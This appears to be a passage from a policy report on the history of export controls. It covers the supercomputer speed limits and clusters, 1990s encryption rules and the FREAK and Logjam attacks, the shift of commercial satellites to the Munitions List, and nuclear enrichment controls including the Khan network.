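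The study's principal author replied that it lacked an assessment of foreign users because the US government did not systematically collect the necessary information. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had the same problem in the follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They asked the security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which military tasks, and received few answers. They found controls still viable but much weaker than before.

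William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the study's evidence at a hearing in September 1998. According to the record, the U.S. Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), he said the study's researchers held company data that they had received in confidence and could not publish. He also thought GAO had asked the wrong question by focusing on whether foreign firms made computers of their own. In his view this hardly mattered, because a buyer in China could get American ones. Thousands were on sale in Europe and Asia, many countries did not control their re-export, and there was a busy second-hand market.

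Reinsch was right that a control can fail because of resellers as well as foreign factories, but the sales figures partly support GAO's objection. By his account, firms had sold millions of computers rated up to 400 MTOPS but only a few thousand rated between 5,000 and 10,000. GAO counted 329 exports above 7,000 MTOPS in the 21 months to September 1997, or fewer than 200 a year. Officials could plausibly have kept track of that many machines. Nobody had worked out what number, between hundreds and millions, would be too many to control, and people outside the study could not settle the question with its confidential data.

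### Computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several computers from the American firm Silicon Graphics for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The US government had refused to let Hewlett-Packard and IBM sell computers to the same ministry, but Silicon Graphics sold its machines without a licence. Johnston cites press reports that they rated about 4,500 MTOPS, a speed that was legal to sell to a civilian buyer in Russia but more than twice the limit for a military one.

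Silicon Graphics said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science. But the website of the institute that bought them described work on nuclear explosives, and a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed the institute as a weapons design centre. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for stricter controls, told Congress that the sale would probably have stayed secret if Mikhailov had not boasted about it.

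There were other illegal sales. GAO refers to 17 computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. These cases showed the weakness of separate limits for civilian and military buyers, because the distinction depended on what the seller knew about the customer, and sellers who asked too many questions risked losing the sale.

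The military value of the computers is harder to judge. An Energy Department study of June 1998 found that China could gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned further nuclear tests. Russia had less to gain because it already had so much test data. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers. Reinsch went further and said that American engineers had built the weapons then in the US arsenal with computers rated below 1,000 MTOPS. If so, the controls could at most slow the improvement of existing arsenals.

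Congress responded to the Russian sales by leaving less to exporters' judgement. Under a law passed in late 1997, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence.

Officials also had to visit every such computer after delivery. A visit could confirm that the machine was still there, but Energy Department experts told GAO that an owner could easily hide what the machine was doing. China did not agree to visits until June 1998, and then let officials in on its own schedule. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) puts the backlog of checks in China at more than 700.

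### How clusters got past the limit

In August 2000 the administration replaced the two limits for tier 3 with a single limit of 28,000 MTOPS. It expected manufacturers to be selling eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, and set the limit just above that rating. But engineers had already built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from commercially available components. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers, joined by a network, that work on different parts of a problem at the same time.

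In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a buyer could build a cluster with a combined rating of 70,000 from twenty single-chip computers at 3,500 each. Three of the four-chip computers due that autumn, each rated at about 24,000, would also be enough. All of these computers were below the export limit, so a buyer in China could have imported them without a licence.

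In practice, a cluster is slower than the sum of its computers' ratings, because the computers lose time sharing out the work and exchanging results. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If a cluster loses two thirds of its nominal speed, the buyer needs 60 of the single-chip computers or nine of the four-chip ones. Livermore also found that joining computers into a cluster added 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The buyer therefore pays up to about four times as much as it would if the ratings added up, but the rule does not stop it from building as fast a cluster as it can afford.

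A stricter limit would not have solved this. If the United States had let China buy nothing better than the 408-MTOPS personal computer, a laboratory could have reached the same speed with about 515 of them. A cluster that large would probably lose more than two thirds of its speed, so the laboratory would have needed more. A limit on each machine, high or low, fails when buyers can combine machines and nothing limits the total.

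Clusters were poorly suited to problems that do not divide into parts that computers can solve separately, and they could be too slow for battlefield systems. They were also harder to run than to build, because staff had to do much of the scheduling that a supercomputer maker's software would have automated. GAO thought this was a smaller obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. One Indian institute on the Entity List was already advertising its own cluster design.

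US agencies never agreed on how much these drawbacks mattered. A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines, and advised against citing clusters as a reason to decontrol every class of fast computer. The State Department replied that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of cases, if sometimes more slowly, and that America's own weapons laboratories were moving to them. The two positions are compatible, because a control could still have kept an adversary from the few tasks that needed a single machine, but not from fast computing in general.

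GAO collected twelve suggestions from other officials and experts for different ways to decide what to control. Limiting the equipment that joins computers together would have dealt with clusters most directly, but firms all over the world made that equipment. Pentagon officials were considering a narrower control on traditional supercomputers with specialised processors, which could handle problems that clusters could not. Industry experts estimated the market for these at about 300 machines a year, few enough to track.

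### From 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and the end of the measure

In January 2002 the Bush administration raised the limit for tier 3 from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1993 level. Faster chips account for only part of the rise since 1993. The new limit matched a server with 32 Intel Itanium chips, or about 5,900 MTOPS per chip. Each chip's share was therefore 30 times the entire 1993 limit, and the remaining factor of 32 came from allowing 32 chips in one machine.

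The administration justified the new limit by saying that ten companies would soon be selling these servers widely. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, made them. Officials had relied on the industry's forecast instead of studying the market independently. In 2001, the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and it approved all but one. Because the limit was tied to what manufacturers expected to sell, it also didn't preserve a fixed US lead over China or Russia, which a sliding scale is supposed to do.

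Foreign competition did not force the change. The Wassenaar Arrangement's limit was still 28,000 MTOPS, although most members wanted to drop computer hardware from the list. The law also required the administration to assess what the faster computers would do for China's military, but it did not do so. The agency that runs America's nuclear weapons programme had concluded in April 2001 that an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. A computer at the new limit was more than nine times as fast as that, even when running at half its rated speed.

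By then both government and industry considered MTOPS obsolete, but the law on computer exports required the Commerce Department to use it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law. A year later, new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rules.

The replacement measured speed in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the Wassenaar Arrangement had recently adopted it. In 2002 the State Department had dismissed a similar measure as no better than MTOPS and unacceptable to America's partners.

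The United States adopted its version, adjusted peak performance, in April 2006. It gave the specialised processors of traditional supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary ones, so the limit was strictest for the machines that clusters could least easily replace. But it still did not count separate computers that a buyer joined over an ordinary network, whereas the data-centre rule of 2026 adds up the chips at linked sites.

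## Encryption and commercial satellites: two controls that were withdrawn

While officials kept raising the speed limit on exported computers, they also tried to control encryption software, which even the slowest of those computers could run. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of ones and zeros, can read it. The United States classed encryption as a munition, but dropped its limits on encryption strength in January 2000. It also classed commercial satellites as munitions in 1999, then moved most of them back to civilian export controls in 2014.

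### Why encryption counted as a weapon

For most of history, governments and armies kept cryptography largely to themselves. Banisar's *Stopping Science* describes an American effort since the Second World War, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), to limit publicly available cryptography so that the agency could keep monitoring communications worldwide. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official defended the export rules in court on the same ground, saying that foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their communications.

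The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an expert committee, concluded that the controls on encryption were meant to delay its spread. Intelligence officials did not expect to stop it permanently. The controls also let the government learn about the industry and influence the design of its products, because any firm that wanted to export a product had to explain what it could do.

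The State Department, which ran the Munitions List, had more discretion than the Commerce Department, which controlled dual-use goods. The State Department had no deadline for deciding an application, no court could review its decision, and it did not have to consider foreign availability. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and take foreign availability into account.

The controls had exceptions for banks, which could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and for foreign branches of American firms, which could usually get a licence for stronger products. From 1992, companies could also export mass-market software under the easier Commerce rules if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Many programs also used a public key to exchange the secret one, and the public key could be up to 512 bits long. The Council's committee looked for an analysis behind the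 choice of 40 bits and found none. It thought the number was most likely a political compromise.

### How long it takes to try every key

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Someone without the key can try them all in turn, and on average will find the right one halfway through. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this to a 40-bit key with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 92 billion a second, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. At those speeds, trying every key would take:

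| Key length | Possible keys | 1996 computer | 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, or 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The 1998 machine attacked the Data Encryption Standard, a 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in the 1970s. The other figures in its column therefore assume a similar speed on other ciphers. The student found the key in eight days. The Foundation found its key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

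Attackers could use cheaper equipment. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues calculated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996) that a $400 card of programmable chips would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at about eight cents per key. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, an attacker can break a key one bit longer after each doubling for the same money. A fixed limit of 40 bits therefore gave foreign buyers less protection every year.

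Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key. A programmer who knew a good cipher could choose the longer key, while a firm that wanted to build a computer ten times as fast had to solve hard engineering problems. Unlike the limit on supercomputers, the limit on key length therefore gave the United States no difficult engineering step to control.

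### Books, disks and 805 foreign products

Encryption software was also hard to stop at a border. The National Research Council pointed out that a disk holding the software looks like any other disk, that anyone can send the software over a telephone line, and that someone abroad with one copy can make any number more at almost no cost. People could carry the algorithms themselves in their heads.

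The government's attempts to deal with this produced some odd results. It let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption code but not a diskette with the same code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. A foreign reader could type in the code from the book. The government argued that computer-readable code made encryption easier for foreign targets to use, and a federal court accepted this in 1996. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that someone could put encryption software on an American internet site if the folder's name changed every few minutes and a notice reserved the software for US and Canadian users.

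Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell it from abroad. The Cato Institute, which opposed the controls, noted that anyone could download the code for most popular strong ciphers from sites outside the reach of US law.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States as of June 1999, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 used one of five strong ciphers, and the researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. Some foreign sellers told customers that American products came with red tape and might be weak because of export controls.

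The survey shows that foreign encryption was available, but it counted products, not sales or users. An earlier survey had the same limit, and many of its products looked unsafe to the Council's committee, which read the brochures collected for it. One British program accepted a one-character key, which an attacker could guess at once however good the cipher was. Most foreign products were also separate programs that users had to find and install, while American firms could build encryption into software that people already used. Still, foreign governments and companies that cared about secrecy could get strong encryption, and theirs were the messages the NSA most wanted to read.

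### The Bernstein lawsuit and the January 2000 rule

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence for the code, for a paper about the method and for a set of instructions in English, though it later exempted the paper. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated his right to free speech. Philip Zimmermann, who had been criminally investigated for publishing his own encryption program on the internet, gave a statement supporting the case.

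The government argued that it was controlling the code because of its function, not the ideas it expressed. Bernstein's side replied that programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. The trial judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. It found that the rules let officials refuse permission to publish on almost any ground, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. The dissenting judge thought that most people used encryption code to protect their communications and not to express anything.

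That ruling never took full effect. The court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, then sent the case back to the trial judge after the government changed its rules. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The lawsuit put pressure on the government, but no final judgment struck the controls down.

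The government had already been relaxing these controls for several years. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, and let firms export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In 1998 it dropped that condition. A bill to free most encryption exports then gained 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members, but never became law. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would allow exports with keys of any length, and it issued the rule on 14 January 2000.

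The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) lists controls that remained: a government review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and militaries. The new policy still excluded seven countries that the US government accused of sponsoring terrorism. Companies and individuals almost everywhere else could now buy American encryption of any strength.

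### How export ciphers led to FREAK and Logjam

American law never limited encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too, so they did badly at letting permitted use continue. Netscape, whose browser was then the most popular, sold a boxed version in North America that could use keys of 128 bits or more, and let anyone download a version with 40-bit keys. Most of its American users had the weaker version because it was easier to get. The FBI told the Council's committee that export controls might have slowed the spread of encryption within the country.

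When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website's server a list of ciphers and the server picks one. In the 1990s the designers of SSL and its successor TLS, the standards for these connections, added weak "export" ciphers with 512-bit public keys to comply with US law. Many servers still accepted these ciphers after 2000, when the rule no longer applied, so that old software could connect. This seemed safe because modern browsers did not offer them.

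On 3 March 2015, researchers announced FREAK, an attack that could make many browsers use the old export ciphers. An attacker who can intercept the connection changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for export encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key, and a bug makes the browser accept it although the browser never requested it. The attacker breaks the key, works out the session's secret, and can then read or alter everything the user sends. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, put the price of breaking one key at about $100. A server might use the same key until someone restarted it, so breaking one key could expose many users.

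Logjam, which a partly overlapping team published later that year, is a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of exchanging keys. The browser and server agree on a large prime number, and the attacker's work depends mostly on that prime. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues spent a week preparing for a 512-bit prime and could then break each connection that used it in about a minute. Two primes covered 92 percent of the vulnerable popular sites. Logjam needed no bug in the browser, because the standard gave the browser no way to tell a short export key from an ordinary one.

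Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers open to FREAK, and the Logjam team did the same for its own attack:

| Servers | Open to FREAK | Open to Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Secure servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% or 4.9% (the paper gives both) |
| All secure servers | 26.3% | – |

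These are shares of servers that an attacker could have used, so they do not measure how many people lost data. A week after the announcement, the share of trusted servers open to FREAK had fallen to 6.5 percent. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the US government had lifted the rules before engineers drafted the standard in the mid-1990s. That is fair, but the engineers who maintained the software share the blame. Most of the vulnerable popular sites used the same prime, which came with a version of the Apache web server released in 2005, five years after the export limit ended.

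### Why Congress moved satellites to the Munitions List

In the 1990s American companies built most of the world's commercial communications satellites, and some of their customers launched them on Chinese rockets, which were cheap. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American firm Space Systems/Loral crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral and other Western firms reviewed the Chinese investigation of the accident, and their findings reached China without a US licence. Hughes, another American satellite maker, had also discussed an earlier launch failure with Chinese engineers.

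Rockets and long-range missiles have much in common, so advice that makes one more reliable may help with the other. A House committee under Christopher Cox later concluded that the companies had helped China in this way. In October 1998, before the committee reported, Congress passed a law that moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. The Clinton administration had moved them the other way two and a half years before the law passed.

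The leak had consisted of advice about rockets, but the law put new controls on satellites. The Bucy Report had recommended the opposite in 1976, with strict controls on know-how and looser ones on products. The law also covered sales to all foreign buyers, so a sale to Canada or France now needed a State Department licence even if the goods posed no obvious risk there.

### European satellites without American parts

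The Munitions List had no de minimis rule, so a single listed American component put a whole European satellite under US control, and its maker needed US permission to send it to China for launch. Sanctions that Congress imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 made that permission hard to get. A European manufacturer that wanted to sell to Chinese customers, or to customers who wanted a cheap Chinese launch, therefore had good reason to stop buying American parts.

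Alcatel Space, a French company that became part of Thales Alenia Space, developed a version of its satellites that it marketed as free of parts on the American list. A Long March rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, for a Chinese operator in July 2007. In 2011 the European operator Eutelsat launched another on a Chinese rocket. In 2013, however, Aeroflex, an American electronics firm, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports, some of which had ended up in satellites marketed this way. Thales Alenia Space then gave up the product line.

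### Lost sales and the slump in orders

In a 2007 survey by the US Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to the Munitions List rules, or nearly $600 million a year. They put the cost of complying at about $49 million a year. In a second Commerce Department survey, published in 2014, firms estimated that they had lost between about $1 billion and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. These estimates may be too high, because the respondents wanted looser rules and could not be sure why a customer had gone elsewhere. But they may also leave out buyers who never asked an American firm for a quote.

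The fall in market share looks much larger. Estimates quoted in Congress and the trade press put the American share at between 60 and 85 percent before the change and between 25 and 50 percent some years later. The estimates vary widely partly because some measure orders, others revenue and others exports.

Much of the fall in sales came from the end of the telephone and internet boom, soon after the law took effect, when satellite operators cut their orders. Iridium, which had launched dozens of satellites for a worldwide telephone service, went bankrupt in August 1999. A made-up example shows how to separate the two effects. If world orders fell from 30 satellites a year to 10 and the American share fell from 80 percent to 50, American firms would sell 5 satellites instead of 24. With their old share they would have sold 8, so the slump accounts for 16 of the 19 lost sales and the lower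 share for 3.

Even the lost share was not all due to the rule. American firms did unusually well in the late 1990s, when they built the big satellite telephone constellations. European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors, and from 2000 to 2002 the euro was mostly worth less than a dollar, which made their satellites cheaper abroad. The sale of satellites designed to avoid the Munitions List is better evidence that American firms lost business because of the rule, though it covers only a handful of satellites. A slump would not have given anyone a reason to design around the list.

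### The reversal of 2013 and 2014

In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported to Congress that most communications satellites could leave the Munitions List without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 restored the president's power to move them. The new rules came out in May 2014, and most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's list that November. Satellites with sensitive military or intelligence functions stayed on the Munitions List.

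The change did not extend to China. Congress kept a ban on exporting American satellites to China or launching them there, though the president can waive it in individual cases. A foreign satellite bound for China still falls under the rules if it contains a single controlled American part. European firms that want to sell satellites to China still have a reason to avoid American parts, but they no longer have one when selling elsewhere.

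### Free copies and rival suppliers

The limit on encryption failed mainly because copying software costs almost nothing. The same would be true of AI model weights, the files that hold a trained model, once someone had published or stolen them. Nobody can copy a satellite that way, but the satellite rule failed because European firms could already build good satellites and could replace the few American parts they needed. Washington gave them a reason to replace those parts by claiming control over any satellite that contained one.

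An agreement among allies could have solved the satellite problem. If European governments had refused to let their firms sell to China, China would have had few other places to buy a large communications satellite. In December 1998 the allies did reach an agreement on encryption, under which members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. It changed little, because the code was already on the internet and Israel, one of the eight largest producers in the 1999 survey, was not a member.

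This also helps explain why Washington could keep the satellite ban for China while freeing sales to other countries. A satellite is a large object with a known owner, and its launch is public. But any customer allowed to have encryption software could pass it on to one who was not.

### Whom the controls delayed

Defenders of the encryption rules pointed out in the mid-1990s that much of the world's intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. The National Research Council, which criticized the controls in other ways, agreed that they had slowed the use of encryption abroad. American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign firms built encryption into general-purpose software. Most people did not bother to install a separate encryption program, so keeping strong encryption out of popular American products could limit its use even when free alternatives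 existed.

The committee could not say how large the delay was. Strong products were legal in the United States, but few people used encryption there either, so some of the low use abroad must have come from lack of interest. The comparison is imperfect because the export rules also weakened products sold in the United States. The delay also fell partly on the wrong people. Major powers wrote their own ciphers and did not need American ones. Companies and less careful governments went without protection, though careless targets are still useful to an intelligence agency.

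The case for the satellite rule rests on China's launch business and its own satellites. China launched no American-built communications satellites after 1999, and lost both the income and the contact with American engineers. Among its first large satellites of a new domestic design, Sinosat 2 failed soon after its launch in 2006, and one built for Nigeria failed in 2008 after about 18 months. One would expect such failures if the controls had denied China useful experience, but new satellite designs often fail without any embargo. By 2007 a Chinese operator could also buy a French satellite and launch it at home.

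## Uranium enrichment: civil use permitted, weapons use denied

Governments have controlled uranium enrichment under an international treaty since 1970, longer than CoCom existed, in the longest attempt to spread a technology's benefits while withholding its use in weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that can sustain a chain reaction, above the 0.7 percent found in natural uranium. Most power reactors need about 5 percent, while weapons designers prefer more than 90 percent (Holdren 2026, *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*). The same gas centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level.

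### Access in exchange for inspection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in a *Physics Today* article on the centrifuge, describe it as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to have them and accepted permanent inspections. In return, they would get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries that already had weapons would eventually disarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, carries out the inspections, known as safeguards.

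CoCom offered the Soviet Union nothing in return for going without Western technology, so Moscow had good reason to evade the controls. By contrast, a country that accepts the treaty's terms can buy reactors and fuel, and risks losing access to them if it breaks those terms. Inspections also let suppliers check what happens to uranium after a sale, because inspectors can weigh it, measure how enriched it is and find traces of it on equipment. Computing is harder to check. Officials who visited exported supercomputers could not easily tell what the machines were calculating, and anyone inspecting exported AI chips faces the same difficulty.

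### The suppliers' lists

The treaty requires suppliers to sell equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material only under inspection, but it does not define that equipment. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen supplier countries met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a definition. They also wanted to prevent suppliers from winning orders by asking for fewer safeguards.

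The result was the "trigger list", named because exporting anything on it triggers an inspection requirement. According to the Zangger Committee's papers, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book* (2026), the committee's decisions do not legally bind its members. The 39 current members, including China and Russia, each apply the list through their own laws.

The committee's rules covered only exported goods and the material made with them, so a country outside the treaty could run uninspected plants alongside inspected ones. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device, and suppliers concluded that a buyer could misuse technology sold for peaceful purposes. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union and France, met in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group published its own guidelines in 1978, then did almost nothing until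 1991. In those years Pakistan was buying centrifuge parts in Europe, and Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme.

According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, a secret weapons programme, which the group does not name, had bought dual-use items that were not on the control list and used them to build controlled items. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, identifies the buyer as Iraq, which belonged to the treaty. In April 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced that its 27 members would also control dual-use goods. The first dual-use list had about 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*.

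In 1992 the members also agreed to tell one another when they refused a dual-use sale, and not to approve a sale that another member had refused without first consulting that member. This rule is weaker than CoCom's veto but stronger than anything in the Wassenaar Arrangement. That year they also agreed to sell trigger-list goods only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities, which closed the gap that India had exposed. In 2004 the group added an end-use control, which covers unlisted goods if they may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme.

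Permitted civil use largely continued. The group says that its members have refused listed goods to few countries in the treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. A speaker at a seminar held by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1999) thought that public attitudes to nuclear power hindered trade more than the controls did. Both judgements come from the suppliers' side, and many developing countries would dispute them. But unlike the satellite rule, these controls targeted a small number of buyers.

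In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, allowing sales to its inspected civilian plants after it agreed to separate them from its military ones and continue its pause in nuclear testing. The decision brought more of India's industry under inspection. It also gave India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, much of the civil trade that other countries had earned by renouncing such weapons.

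### Why enrichment is hard to divide

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. By Holdren's calculation, enriching uranium to 5 percent for a power reactor takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran Watch's *Iran Moves Closer to a Bomb* puts the share at 70 percent for fuel enriched to 3.5 percent, and 90 percent for the 19.75 percent fuel that some research reactors use. The two sources probably make different assumptions, such as how much uranium-235 is left in the waste, so small differences between their figures mean little.

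The early steps of enrichment take so much of the effort because they remove most of the unwanted atoms. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are the heavier uranium-238. Reaching 5 percent uranium-235 without losing any of the 7 means removing about 860 of the heavier atoms. Going from 5 to 90 percent means removing only about 132 more. The work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, and real plants lose some uranium-235, but most of the work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor.

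Limiting a plant's size does not solve the problem either. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make material for dozens of weapons a year. Iran's capacity before June 2025 was 60,000 to 100,000 units of separative work a year, according to Holdren, while its one power reactor, at Bushehr, needed about 150,000. Iran had too little capacity to fuel that reactor, which runs on Russian fuel, but more than a small weapons programme would need.

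The supercomputer limits relied on military tasks needing faster machines than most civilian buyers needed. Enrichment is the reverse, because civil fuel production needs more capacity than weapons do, so any limit low enough to rule out weapons would also rule out making fuel on a useful scale. Governments have to watch what a plant produces instead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) recommends limits on the number and type of centrifuges, along with monitors that report enrichment levels directly to the IAEA.

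Suppliers could also try to persuade countries to buy their fuel abroad, which is usually cheaper. But Wood and colleagues calculate that even if enriching at home cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 percent more. A government might reasonably pay that to protect itself against a cut-off, and one that wants the option of a weapon can give the same reason. Many countries also resist new limits on enrichment because they are disappointed with the treaty's bargain. None of the original nuclear powers had disarmed when Wood and colleagues wrote.

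### What inspectors can detect

Safeguards are meant to reveal a country's attempt to make weapons material early enough for other governments to respond. The fear of exposure is supposed to deter countries from trying, but safeguards cannot physically stop them. Centrifuges make timely detection and response harder. A country can quickly switch a centrifuge plant from making fuel to making weapons material, perhaps before other governments agree on what to do. It can also hide a centrifuge plant much more easily than a reactor, because the plant uses little power and looks like an ordinary factory.

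Iran's programme showed both the weakness and the value of inspection. Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts from abroad in 1987 and hid the work from inspectors for more than fifteen years, until sources outside government revealed it in August 2002. Once inspectors knew where to look, they found that Iran had failed to declare enrichment experiments. They also found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some equipment had come from abroad. Investigators eventually traced the supplies to Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani who ran the largest known black market in centrifuges.

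In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

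Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr reactor. Bombing did far more immediate damage to Iran's known capacity than export controls ever had, but it also left other governments knowing less about what remained.

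### The Khan network and the Malaysian workshop

In the 1970s Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. After India's test he copied blueprints for Urenco's centrifuges and returned to Pakistan. There he used the designs and his European contacts to build a plant that enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first nuclear bomb. The trigger list covered goods that a company wanted to export, so it did little to stop an employee from taking drawings home.

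Khan later sold old centrifuge parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Iraq turned him down because it feared a trap. Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark* reports that he confessed to illegal sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how the network operated, based mostly on the testimony of B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who arranged shipments. Tahir told the police that in the mid-1990s Iran paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, for two containers of used centrifuges. The network split its orders among suppliers in several countries to hide where the parts came from. Some suppliers probably knew what they were making, but others did not because many of the parts resembled equipment for oil drilling or water treatment.

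In 2001 Tahir offered a contract to Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff at its factory in Shah Alam. According to the police, he told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant he had placed in the factory took back the drawings after each part was finished and deleted the computer files, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The company bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not controlled, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm. Between December 2002 and August 2003, Scomi sent four shipments to Dubai.

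The police concluded that none of this broke Malaysian law. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, its atomic energy law did not cover such parts, and its agreement with the IAEA covered nuclear material but not machinery. Even a stricter law might have failed, because when the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's own nuclear experts, the experts could not confirm that the parts were for centrifuges.

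On 4 October 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held 25,000 centrifuge parts in boxes with the Malaysian company's logo, according to the Taipei Times (2008). Five weeks later, officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 asked the Malaysian police to help with an ongoing investigation of the network, which intelligence agencies rather than licensing officers had exposed. Britain and the United States then persuaded Libya to give up its programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States.

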